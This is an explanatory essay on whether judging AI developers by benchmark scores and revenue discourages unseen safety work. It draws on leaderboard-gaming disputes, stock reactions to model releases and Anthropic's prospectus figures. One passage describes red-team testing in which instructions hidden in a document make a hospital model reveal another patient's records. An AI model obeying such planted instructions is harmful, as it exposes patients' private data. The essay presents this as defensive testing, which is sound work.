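# Benchmark scores and revenue as the results by which AI developers are judged

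## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Frontier developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. Investors, customers and the press judge them largely by benchmark scores and product growth. Capability benchmarks are fixed sets of tasks, scored the same way for every model, that measure what a model can do. Developers often report product growth as run-rate revenue, which is the revenue of a recent month or quarter scaled up to a full year. Neither number accounts for accidents that have not happened yet. The worry is that judging developers by these numbers favours those who spend too little on preventing such accidents.

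Suppose two developers, A and B, have the same benchmark scores and revenue. A spent four months looking for ways its newest model could help someone build a biological weapon, paid outsiders to attack its safeguards, and fixed the weaknesses they found. B ran a short version of the same tests and released its model. Nothing has gone badly wrong at either company. An investor who compares them sees identical figures, and a customer sees two equally good products. If B used the months it saved to start on its next model, its figures will soon look better than A's.

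B's model may contain a latent safety failure, meaning a defect in a model or its safeguards that could cause serious harm but has not yet become apparent. A's model may contain one too, but this is less likely because A did hidden safety work, meaning work that makes latent safety failures less likely without raising scores or revenue. The work can count as hidden even if A publishes a long report about it, as long as scores and revenue stay the same.

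An experiment produced a mild version of the contrast between A and B. The second edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review that governments initiated at a 2023 summit, describes a study of language models that researchers had trained further to sound warm. The warm models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. Users can encounter these errors, whereas nobody has encountered the defect that separates A from B.

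Buyers can see the results of plenty of safety work. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, describes a travel agency whose chatbot gives unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agency's reputation suffers, so it has a reason to pay for a safer model. Economists would call a model's everyday reliability an experience good, because a buyer can judge it after using the model. Protection against a rare catastrophe is closer to a credence good, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after use. A customer would most likely get a year of trouble-free service from either A or B.

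### Four links

The claim that judging by scores and growth produces too little safety work is a chain:

1. High scores and fast growth bring a developer rewards, chiefly capital and customers.
2. Scores and growth miss latent safety failures.
3. The rewards change how much hidden safety work developers do, or they decide which developers grow.
4. The result is underinvestment, meaning less hidden safety work than would be best once harm to everyone counts, and not only harm to the developer.

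Any one of these can fail while the others hold. Buyers might choose on price or stick with what their staff already use, so that a benchmark lead brings in little revenue. Customers might learn of a developer's near misses and leave, in which case revenue would reflect safety. Hidden safety work might shrink from a level that was wastefully high, which would not be underinvestment.

Developers might also choose not to respond to the rewards. Anthropic filed in October 2026 for a first public sale of shares. The blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that a single share held collectively by the founders will carry 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, however many shares the public buys. Founders with that much control can fund work that the market ignores. They may not do so, however, and thezvi reads the filing as Anthropic playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices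 for safety.

So each piece of evidence must count only toward the link it tests. A study that connects benchmark leads to investment does not show whether anyone cut a test short to get the lead.

### Changing developers and choosing among them

Rewards can reduce hidden safety work in two ways. In an incentive effect, a developer changes its behaviour because of what others reward. For example, developer A notices that four months of testing brought in no extra customers and plans for one month next time. In a selection effect, developers that behave in a certain way gain market share, even if none of them changes its behaviour. For example, developer A keeps testing for four months and developer B for one, but B gets more of the capital and customers, so the typical model on the market eventually has had only one month of testing.

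*Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (Alchian, 1950) gives the classic account of selection among firms. Alchian imagined thousands of travellers who leave Chicago on roads they pick at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Soon the only people still driving are on that road. If the petrol is moved to a different road, the pattern of traffic changes, although no traveller has changed route. In Alchian's account, realised profits play the role of petrol. Firms that make them survive, whatever their owners were trying to do. The account predicts the make-up of the surviving group, which can change even if no single firm reforms or goes bad.

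Alchian added that the more uncertain the world is, the more likely profits are to go to the venturesome and lucky rather than the careful. Rare accidents are an example. A careless developer with a 2% risk of disaster each year (an invented figure) has about a 90% chance of going five years without a disaster, and its record would then look the same as a careful rival's.

Incentive and selection effects call for different evidence. An incentive effect should show up inside a company, as shorter tests or broken promises when competition increases. A selection effect would appear in market shares. It can leave every company's habits and motives unchanged, so a researcher who interviewed staff about commercial pressure could miss it completely.

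Frontier developers also differ from Alchian's firms in what they need to survive. Many are startups that run at enormous losses, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025), and they depend on the next round of funding. A startup that fails to grow revenue as promised can lose its backers. Some developers face much more of this pressure than others. By thezvi's account, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026 and still held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it was in no danger of running out of money. But it warned in its filing, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* recounts, that slower growth than expected could strain its finances, because many of its infrastructure costs are fixed while its revenue depends on how much customers use its models.

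### Best for the developer and best for everyone

Whether a developer underinvests in safety work depends on the standard used, and the most profitable amount for the developer is usually not the best amount for everyone. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that three more months of testing would cost $500 million and lower the chance of a $200 billion accident by one percentage point. Expected damage would fall by $2 billion, so the testing would be well worth its cost for everyone taken together. But if the developer would bear only $20 billion of the damage, through lawsuits, fines and lost customers, its own expected loss would fall by just $200 million, which is less than the testing would cost it.

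Companies have a market incentive to invest in safety when the harm their products cause also hurts them. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) sets out the standard view from law and economics that if consumers prefer safer products and act on that preference, unsafe products sell less or at lower prices. Companies are likely to underinvest in safety when harm to consumers does not lead to matching losses for the company, whether through lower revenue, a damaged reputation, fines or successful lawsuits.

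Harm to outsiders and poor visibility are separate causes of a shortfall, though people often confuse them. Investors who could inspect every test that A and B ever ran, but cared only about returns, would still want no more testing than protects the company's own money. In the example above, they would vote against the extra three months. Poor visibility adds to the shortfall because some customers would pay A more for a safer model but cannot tell it from B's. A therefore does less testing than would benefit even its own shareholders if customers could see the work. Judging developers by scores and revenue causes only this second part of the shortfall. The part caused by harm to outsiders would remain under any measure that investors used to protect their returns.

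The outsiders include the developer's rivals. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that a serious incident at any frontier developer could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation on it. A developer that counts only its own losses leaves these costs out too. Tsoy's formal model therefore has a third yardstick, the level of safety spending that maximizes the industry's combined profit. The company that supplies the AI model may spend less on safety than both this level and the level that is best for market welfare. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks, so the analysis applies more directly to the travel agency's chatbot than to A and B.

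### Who judges, and what they can observe

Private investors can question a developer's managers and bargain for information before they invest. What they learn about safety seldom becomes public, so it is hard to tell how much they ask about it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* argues that managers probably put short-term revenue growth ahead of long-term safety.

Boston 25 News counted 93 pages of risk factors in Anthropic's 335-page prospectus for public investors, against 38 in SpaceX's equivalent filing of more than 250 pages. Some of Anthropic's disclosures are strikingly candid. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company acknowledged new models could arrive too fast for it to evaluate and safeguard them. NDTV Profit adds that the company makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release and cannot guarantee its safeguards.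 But a risk factor describes how things could go wrong without measuring the work that went into preventing it, so A and B could both print the same 93 pages. Jay Ritter, a finance professor, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks.

Financial figures are much easier to compare, although they need some care. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, by thezvi's account, which is more than the $16.3 billion that Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* gives for the whole first half of the year. Four times the quarterly figure gives a run-rate of about $67 billion, while revenue over the twelve months to the end of September was $35 billion. Both figures are correct, but the run-rate assumes a pace that the company has not yet sustained for a year, and auditors don't sign off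 on run-rates. Investors' appetite for growth is clear from thezvi's description of that quarter's 45% revenue increase as "not good growth".

Public trading also lets researchers run event studies, in which they compare a share's return around an event, such as a safety incident, with the return they would have expected without it. The method needs a market price, so it works poorly for developers that are still privately held.

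Business buyers can try a model on their own work before they sign a contract, and they learn afterwards how often it fails. But they lack information that, according to Bengio and colleagues, developers have and outsiders mostly do not: the training data, the safety problems that came up during development, and the results of internal evaluations. Individual users have even less to go on, mainly their own experience and the brand's reputation. Reporters can publish score tables and investigate accidents after they happen, but they have very little to write about when four months of testing prevents an accident.

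### The two International AI Safety Reports

The closest to an official statement of the claim is in the two editions of the *International AI Safety Report*. The 2025 edition, from a group of 96 experts chaired by Bengio (2025), starts with costs. Training a frontier model is very expensive (an estimated $40 million for OpenAI's GPT-4, a small sum by later standards), while answering one more query costs a few cents. The leading company can therefore serve a huge market cheaply, and the runner-up is at a serious disadvantage. If a developer can take the lead by skimping on tests, it has a strong reason to do so, which is an incentive effect. The report also describes the selection effect. In highly competitive markets where moving first is an advantage, risk-taking tends to be rewarded and "may become prevalent among surviving firms".

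Support for this came from theory and from other industries. In early commercial aviation, for example, airlines with thin margins sometimes cut corners on safety procedures. The parallel is useful but loose, because everyone knows at once when a plane has crashed and whose plane it was. Bengio conceded that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were "currently lacking".

In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues put more weight on who bears the harm. Companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and many of the harms fall on third parties. Their example is someone using an AI system to make intimate imagery of a person without that person's consent. The victim is harmed, but the harm is not counted in the cost of developing the product. A developer that delays a release for more testing also risks losing market share to a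 less careful competitor. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but Bengio and colleagues found limited evidence on whether these work in the long run. They say only that market dynamics "may" pull companies away from the socially best level of risk reduction, and they don't estimate how far.

Neither edition's argument depends on benchmarks, because competition and harm to third parties would create the same pressure without published scores. Scores and revenue add a reason why a careful developer might struggle to recover the cost of its care, even from customers and investors who want that care.

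The 2025 edition also gives the best counterargument, which is that a company releasing risky models could lose its reputation and its users' trust. Over the long term, this could give developers stronger reasons to invest in safety than short-term competition suggests. But it only works if people notice a failure and trace it to the right developer soon enough to matter to whoever sets the testing budget. That is least likely for the harms the 2026 edition describes, which are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. It is more likely for a spectacular accident with an obvious culprit, and the incidents of 2026 offer some evidence of how investors and customers respond to one.

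## How a benchmark score brings a developer money and customers

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026. The next day Artificial Analysis, a company that runs the same tests on every major model, ranked K3 third on its Intelligence Index, with a score of 57. Shares in Zhipu AI, a rival Chinese developer, fell 35.1% over those two days. Demand for K3 soon exceeded Moonshot's computing capacity, and the company temporarily stopped taking new subscribers.

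In *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, Taboga (2026), of the Bank of Italy, compares this episode with the launch of another Chinese model eighteen months earlier. The paper presents scores, prices and share returns side by side. But a release also brings news about costs and competition, so judging how much of the reaction is due to the score requires some care.

### From the test run to the shortlist

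A developer usually runs its new model on well-known benchmarks and publishes the results in a launch table, next to results for rival models. The developer chooses which benchmarks to include. When Artificial Analysis dropped three tests from its index in January 2026, VentureBeat noted that AI companies had long cited those tests in their marketing.

Readers can check the launch table against an independent index. Running the whole index on K3 cost $2,437, according to Taboga's figures. The model wrote about 130 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), roughly twice the median for other models. At that price, an outside company can afford to test every important release under the same conditions.

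A single number is also easy to report. In August 2026 the software developer Simon Willison (2026) headlined a blog post about a new model, Qwen 3.8 27B, with its score of 52 on the index. He called the score "truly astonishing" because it was one point behind that of a model with almost 28 times as many parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Readers could understand the achievement from the scores without trying either model.

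According to VentureBeat, business buyers also follow these rankings closely. Artificial Analysis makes this easier by regrouping its tests by profession. Its *Capability Indexes Methodology*, for example, gives simulated office projects 30% of the weight in the finance and accounting index and business knowledge 25%. A bank could use that index to shortlist models before running its own tests.

### How Artificial Analysis computes its index

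The index is a weighted average of test results. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the November 2026 version, which has nine tests in four categories that count for 25% each: knowledge work, coding, science and general. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka gives an example from the previous version. Mistral Large 4 scored 40.6 in knowledge work, 18.9 in coding, 13.0 in science and 31.7 in general, which average about 26, its official total.

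Some of the nine tests have right answers that a program can mark, but others take more judgement to mark. AA-Briefcase, which makes up 15% of the index, gives a model 91 tasks from simulated business projects, with thousands of source files to search through. Models made by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google then judge the work, checking each piece against pass-or-fail criteria and comparing pairs of submissions for quality of analysis and presentation. All three companies have products in the ranking, and Artificial Analysis mixes their judges to reduce favouritism towards any one family of models.

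The comparisons produce a rating, which the index converts to a number between 0 and 1:

$$s = \frac{\text{rating} - 500}{2000}$$

Anything below 0 counts as 0 and anything above 1 counts as 1. A model with a rating of 1,500 gets 0.5, which is worth 7.5 of the 15 points available. Another 100 rating points would add 0.75 points to its total.

A few parts of the index reward good conduct. One test, worth 5% of the score, gives no credit for a task if the model breaks a rule while completing it. Another 5% depends on how rarely the model makes up an answer. But these parts can detect only misbehaviour that the tests happen to provoke.

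Artificial Analysis used nine versions of its index between January and November 2026, partly because the older tests had become too easy for models. K3 got its 57 in July under a version that gave 34% of the weight to agent tasks, in which a model carries out a series of steps with software tools. Mistral's 26 came from a different set of tests with different weights, so an investor would learn very little from comparing the two scores directly. Artificial Analysis also changes the index to limit gaming. In September it raised the weight of tests with private tasks or answers from 40% to 45%, since a developer cannot train a model on questions it has never seen.

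### How Arena turns votes into a ranking

Arena, formerly LMArena, measures what people like. A visitor to its site types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, explain how the site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that people also use to rank sports teams and video-game players. Each model gets a rating R, and on the conventional scale the chance that model A beats model B is

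$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

The site's software calculates the ratings that best fit all the votes. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their matches, and a model rated 17 points above should win about 52%. Beating a strong opponent raises a model's rating more than beating a weak one. The method can rank two models that have never met, as long as a chain of other matches connects them. It assumes that the votes are a fair sample of each model's performance, but Singh and colleagues argue that some developers have found a way to violate this assumption.

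Small rating gaps between closely ranked models often mean nothing. In sample results that accompany *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's published code for computing its rankings, OpenAI's o3 has a rating of 1,079 and xAI's Grok 3 has 1,071, with three models in between. The uncertainty ranges of all five overlap, so their order could be due to chance, but a developer can still advertise the higher place.

### Two Chinese releases and the stock market

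Both of Taboga's models were close to the frontier on release and had open weights (parameters that anyone may download and run) or a promise of them, but their prices were very different. DeepSeek R1, released in January 2025, roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematical and scientific reasoning but cost $2.19 per million output tokens, against $60 for o1-preview. K3 cost $15, about half the price of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models ahead of it on the index. K3 also used more tokens for the same work, so it was only 29% cheaper than Sol across all the index tests.

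The table gives the change in price over the days in which Taboga thinks the market reacted.

| | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Zhipu AI | no figure | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | no figure | −17.1% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Tencent | +1.4% | −1.3% |
| Xiaomi | +0.7% | +3.9% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
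| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |

In January 2025, Nvidia and other suppliers of computing hardware suffered most of the damage. Taboga attributes this to investors' reaction to R1's reported cost. If developers could build and run such a model so cheaply, they might need far fewer chips than investors had assumed. R1's benchmark scores mattered because they made the comparison with expensive models credible, but a high score at the usual price would have been much less alarming for Nvidia.

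K3 is a better test of the score's effect because it came with no comparable claim about costs, and share prices fell most at companies that sold similar models. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 had been the highest-scoring open-weight model on the index until K3 was released. Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi also build open-weight models but have many other businesses, and their shares barely moved. Taboga concludes that a near-frontier rival most threatens developers that sell little besides their models. The American figures fit this conclusion less well, since Alphabet and Meta are also diversified and their shares fell by 6.5% and 5.2%.

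Taboga warns against treating any of these figures as the effect of a release. They are raw price changes, not adjusted for how each share would have moved without the release. Companies were reporting earnings during both periods. The K3 period also overlapped with a wider fall in semiconductor shares and renewed escalation in the war between the United States and Iran. Other news could have made the reaction look larger or smaller than it was, so he does not treat the figures as upper limits either.

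A war or a general fall in technology shares would not easily explain why Zhipu lost a third of its value while Tencent lost 1.3%, so investors were probably reacting at least partly to the new competitor. It is harder to tell which information about K3 they used. Artificial Analysis published its result on 17 July, the last day of the period, so some of the selling probably came earlier, when investors had mainly Moonshot's own launch figures. They were also learning K3's price and Moonshot's plan to release the model's weights openly at the same time.

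Moonshot had no listed shares whose price could rise. But in the days after the release, it was pursuing a Hong Kong stock-market listing at a valuation of about $30 billion, according to press reports that Taboga cites. Its lead over the best American models lasted only a few days, until Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 and took first place on the index.

### What larger samples of releases add

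Two episodes are very few, but *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) covers 65 releases. It uses data on 380 trillion tokens of use from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to more than 400 models. The paper estimates how closely each listed company's share price had followed the weekly growth in AI use, then compares the most exposed fifth of companies with the least exposed fifth around each release.

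From the day of release to five trading days later, the most exposed companies had stock returns 1.7 percentage points higher across 29 releases by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Adjusting for other known influences on returns, such as company size and recent momentum, reduced the gap to 0.9 points, and the evidence for this smaller gap was fairly weak (significant only at the 10% level). Some of the gap had opened before the release, perhaps because traders expected the release. Reactions to 36 releases by other developers were smaller.

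This is decent evidence that a frontier release changes what investors think other companies are worth, but it's little evidence of how the developer is rewarded. The S&P 500 company with the highest estimated exposure was AppLovin, which sells advertising software for mobile apps. The study also classifies releases by developer rather than by score, so a disappointing model from OpenAI counts as a frontier release and an excellent one from a newcomer does not. Investors may just pay more attention to well-known developers.

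*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) examines how US government bond yields moved around 47 AI model releases, 23 open-weight and 24 closed, from late 2022 to 2025. The 30-year yield fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around closed releases, measured from 15 trading days before to 15 after. It rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points around open ones, although that rise was less certain. Björkegren found no meaningful difference when he grouped the releases by Arena score instead, or by how far they were from the best model at the time.

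That result is evidence against the idea that every market reacts strongly to a high score. But a 30-year bond yield depends on growth, inflation and borrowing across the whole economy, and a developer could win billions of dollars of business without moving it. Björkegren also took the scores from a single snapshot in August 2025, which may not match what investors saw on the day of release. His study doesn't rule out a large reward to the developer itself from backers who care a great deal about its ranking.

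### How developers bend a score that pays

Developers behave as though ranking matters. Singh and colleagues found that Meta tested 27 unnamed models on Arena's main leaderboard in March 2025, just before it released Llama 4, and that Google tested ten between January and March. A developer could test several variants privately and publish only its favourite's score.

Publishing only the highest-rated of several variants raises the published score even if all the variants are equally good. Each rating includes some luck, because only a limited number of people have voted, and the highest is likely to be a lucky one. If the random error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest-rated of ten identical models will on average look about 15 points better than it is. With twenty models, the average gain is about 19 points.

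Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site with two identical copies of a small model. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the uncertainty ranges overlapped, so the result showed only ordinary noise. That is true, and a developer that could publish only the higher-scoring copy would gain four places from that noise without improving its model.

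The paper and LMArena disagree about how much developers gain in practice. The paper's simulations show a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another, which is hard to reconcile. LMArena says the larger figure comes from an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differ. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to nothing as new votes come in. LMArena is probably right that a gain from pure luck fades, since new visitors keep voting after a release, but the headlines from launch week may last longer.

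Real differences between variants persist. In a second experiment, Singh and colleagues submitted two versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release. The versions scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine other models in between. LMArena considers finding such differences a benefit of private testing, because it helps a developer identify its best model. But the variant that wins the most votes is the best one only if voters want the same things as the people who will use it.

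Meta's Llama 4 Maverick model rose to second place on the leaderboard in early April 2025, and users were puzzled because they did not find it that good. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, a press article, reports that the version on the leaderboard may have been slightly different from the one they could use, and "optimized for conversationality". If so, Meta's customers could not get the model that had earned the high score.

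Private testing also gives a developer more of the requests that Arena's visitors type, and the developer can train on them. Singh and colleagues trained a model on data that was 70% from Arena. Its win rate on ArenaHard, an automated test that resembles Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the benefit on other tasks was limited. LMArena replies that ArenaHard uses a model as its judge and a fixed set of 500 items, so the gain might not carry over to human votes.

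Both sides have a commercial interest in the dispute. Several of the paper's authors work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. LMArena (2025) began selling evaluation services that September, and its intended customers include the developers it ranks. LMArena says that any developer may test variants, as far as LMArena's capacity allows, and that it published its policy in March 2024. It also promised that if a developer had tested more than ten models at once, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived. Willison was unimpressed by LMArena's first reply to the paper and argued that a developer who can quietly drop low scores has a strong incentive to game the system.

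Benchmarks with right answers also have flaws. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, a popular test of software repair, in February 2026 and found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training. It also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had checks that rejected correct solutions. A score can also depend on the harness, the software that feeds a model its task and carries out its actions. On one day in September 2026, ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI-3 reasoning test, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing long tasks. Customers who use those features may care more about the second score, but only the first allows a fair comparison with other models.

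### Whether buyers ignore public scores

A sensible buyer might therefore ignore the rankings and test models on its own work. Many OpenRouter customers can do this easily. In the study by Borri and colleagues, the average account uses more than five models, and 70% of users buy from at least two providers, so they can compare answers and switch providers the same day. But these customers are not typical, since OpenRouter handles only about 2% of the world's AI use and probably attracts an unusual number of software developers. Some may also use different models for different jobs without comparing them.

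Spending patterns show that buyers care about more than scores. Taboga cites a study of OpenRouter from May to September 2025, when open-weight models reached about 90% of the performance of closed ones. The open-weight models cost an average of $0.23 per million tokens, against $1.86 for closed models, yet closed models still handled about 80% of the tokens. Taboga thinks customers were paying for reliability, connections to their other software and not having to switch models. Banks and hospitals also need a supplier they can hold to a contract. Alternatively, the last 10% of performance may have been worth a lot to customers, in which case capability was a major reason for their choice.

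Customers switch developers if the saving is large enough. The startup Lindy reportedly saved several million dollars by moving all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek. By July 2026 the closed models of the four leading American developers had only 23% of OpenRouter's traffic, although their total use had grown almost fortyfold in eighteen months.

Public scores still matter to companies that run their own trials, because no company can carefully test 400 models. A good score can get a developer onto the shortlist, and the company can then choose based on its trial, the price and the contract. Moonshot gained a rush of subscribers within days of K3's release, too soon for many of them to have finished a long trial. The price may have attracted some of them, and nobody has separated those customers from the ones who came for the score.

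How much a developer needs a high score depends on what else it can offer. Google can sell a slightly weaker model alongside its search engine and cloud services to customers who already use both. A company that sells only access to a model has to get back onto customers' shortlists whenever a competitor moves ahead, and it stands to lose the most if its next release is late.

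## How customer choice becomes revenue and revenue becomes valuation

Anthropic told investors in its S-1, the prospectus for its share sale, that "substantially all of our revenue" comes from AI tools, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Outsiders can use the figures in the prospectus and its November amendments to trace how customers' choices pay for the next model. As customers use Claude more, Anthropic's run-rate revenue rises. Investors value the company at a multiple of that revenue and give it capital, which it spends on computing power to train a better model and serve more customers.

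### From a choice of model to run-rate revenue

Most of Anthropic's revenue depends on usage. A software company that picks Claude for its programmers pays a small fee for every token, so its bill grows as they use the model more. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* gives the formula by which Anthropic turns recent bills into a yearly figure:

$$\text{run-rate} = 13 \times \text{usage fees over 28 days} + 12 \times \text{monthly subscription fees}$$

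Usage fees of $3.2 billion over four weeks and monthly subscriptions of $450 million (both invented) would give a run-rate of $47 billion. The formula multiplies the four weeks of usage fees by 13, so if a customer spends an extra $10 million on a one-off project during those weeks, the run-rate goes up by $130 million.

Customers who start with a small purchase can later spend much more. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention, which compares existing customers' spending with what they spent a year earlier, was about 900% at the end of September 2026. On average, a customer that had spent $100,000 was now spending $900,000. The number of customers spending at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to more than 11,900. But customers can also cut their spending quickly, because many large clients have no long-term contract. Business Today's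 *Anthropic IPO* reports that two customers supplied nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025.

According to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, Anthropic estimated that customers breaking its terms of service provided 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue, and these customers probably include rival developers training models on Claude's answers. That share of nine months' revenue is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Banning a paying customer for breaking the terms lowers Anthropic's run-rate immediately, while any harm the ban prevents never appears in its accounts.

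Reported revenue also depends on who sells the model. Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms brought in 47% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, according to a Reuters report cited in 24 Chasa's *Anthropic подаде документи за излизане на борсата*. Rolfes's *Anthropic* (2026), a research note for the financial data company PitchBook, explains that Anthropic counts the customer's whole payment as revenue. If a customer pays Amazon $100 for Claude and Amazon keeps $20 (a hypothetical split), Anthropic reports $100. A rival that reported only its own share would look smaller even if it received the same amount.

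Anthropic left its third-quarter results out of the original S-1 and added them on 2 November. The table uses figures from Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. The first-quarter figures are the half-year totals minus the second-quarter figures.

| 2026 | Revenue | Revenue times four | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| January–March | $4.7bn | $18.9bn | −$1.7bn |
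| April–June | $11.6bn | $46.2bn | +$1.0bn |
| July–September | $17.0bn | $67.8bn | −$0.6bn |

Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. The increase in dollars also shrank, from $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion. Price cuts in new model versions and contract discounts reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). A developer that halves its prices needs twice as much usage to keep its revenue level.

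### What business buyers can check

thezvi attributes the slower quarter partly to the models. Users disliked several versions of Claude Opus, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive, and there were data-retention issues with Anthropic's Fable model. Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase*, from an analyst firm, lists reliability and security among the qualities under intense scrutiny in the market. These are informed opinions about what matters to buyers, but they don't show how much extra a buyer would pay for any of it.

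Buyers can check some safety-related qualities quite well. A hospital that wants a model to summarise patient records can ask how long the developer will keep the records and whether the developer will train on them, then put the answers in the contract. It still has to trust the developer to comply, but it could sue over a breach. The hospital can test reliability by running the model on old records that its doctors have already summarised. It can also hire people to attack the system, for example by hiding instructions in a document to make the model reveal another patient's details.

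All of these checks protect the hospital. It has much less reason to find out whether the same model would help a stranger make a pathogen, since the stranger would use a different account and the hospital would not be responsible. Most hospitals don't employ anyone who could run such a test. Even if the model refused a few hundred dangerous requests, the hospital would still know very little about how the model would respond to a new kind of attack.

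Some safeguards are easy to see but inconvenient for customers. Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5.2 to vetted organisations through verification programmes for cybersecurity and biomedical research, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). A security firm may approve of the vetting in principle and still choose a competitor that lets it start immediately.

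### Whether safety sells

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says the company has shown "that it's possible to build carefully and succeed commercially", Observer reports. According to Boston 25 News, Anthropic courts business customers by stressing how seriously it takes safety. This pitch makes sense because a business that puts a model in front of its own customers will want it to behave predictably, and some of the research that makes a model less likely to cause a disaster may also make it more predictable in everyday use.

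Anthropic's growth supports the modest version of Amodei's claim, that care has not prevented success. Its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was about thirteen times that of a year earlier. But the growth doesn't show that customers paid for the care, because Anthropic was also selling some of the best coding tools available, and a buyer who cared only about code would have had good reason to choose them. Rolfes reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 69.2% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro, against 58.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and that Claude had 54% of the business market for AI coding.

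Customers pay extra for some models even when cheaper ones are available. In August 2026, open-weight models handled more than half of the text traffic on Vercel, a platform for software developers, but Anthropic received nearly two-thirds of the spending there, according to Yeni Şafak. Some of these customers may trust Anthropic more than the developers of cheaper models, while others may give Claude the difficult jobs and send routine work elsewhere. Either reason would produce this spending pattern.

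More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, Yeni Şafak reports. The figure doesn't show whether customers choose Anthropic for its models' capability or for its reputation, since those drawn by reputation would probably move to its newer models too.

The slow third quarter is somewhat better evidence against the stronger claim. If thezvi is right that weaker models held back growth, Anthropic's reputation for safety did not make up for them. But he also mentions a possible seasonal dip, and one quarter is too little data to separate the causes.

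Customers cannot inspect most of a developer's safety work, so they buy based on the developer's reputation for care. This is a more serious problem for Amodei's argument. Safety probably does sell where customers can check it, as with reliability and data handling, but the evidence on buyers gives his argument little support where the safety work is hidden.

According to Yeni Şafak, Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that its safety measures might make its models improve more slowly than those of less restrained rivals. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that the company also told investors its success depends largely on continuing to develop the most capable models. Anthropic plainly thinks investors should know that it might lose the capability lead on which its sales depend because of its safety measures, though these warnings are not forecasts.

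### What a billion dollars of run-rate is worth

In May 2026 investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion, including the money they had just invested. That was 20.5 times its run-rate of about $47 billion. If that multiple holds, every extra $1 billion of run-rate adds about $20 billion to the company's value. Customers need to spend only $77 million more on usage over 28 days to add $1 billion of run-rate.

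The ratio of valuation to revenue varies a lot between companies. In the comparison by Rolfes, OpenAI's valuation was 26 to 34 times its run-rate revenue and xAI's was 78 times. Investors valued the startup SSI at $32 billion when it had no revenue, because of what they hoped its research would produce. A developer can therefore raise money without revenue if investors believe strongly enough in its future models.

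Rolfes also worked backwards from the $965 billion to what Anthropic would have to earn. The note assumes that investors want a return of 12% a year and that growth eventually settles at 3%. On those terms, Anthropic would need $120 billion to $135 billion of free cash flow (the cash left after running costs and investment) in 2030. A standard valuation formula gives almost the same answer:

$$V = \frac{F_{2030}}{r-g} \times \frac{1}{(1+r)^{3.5}}$$

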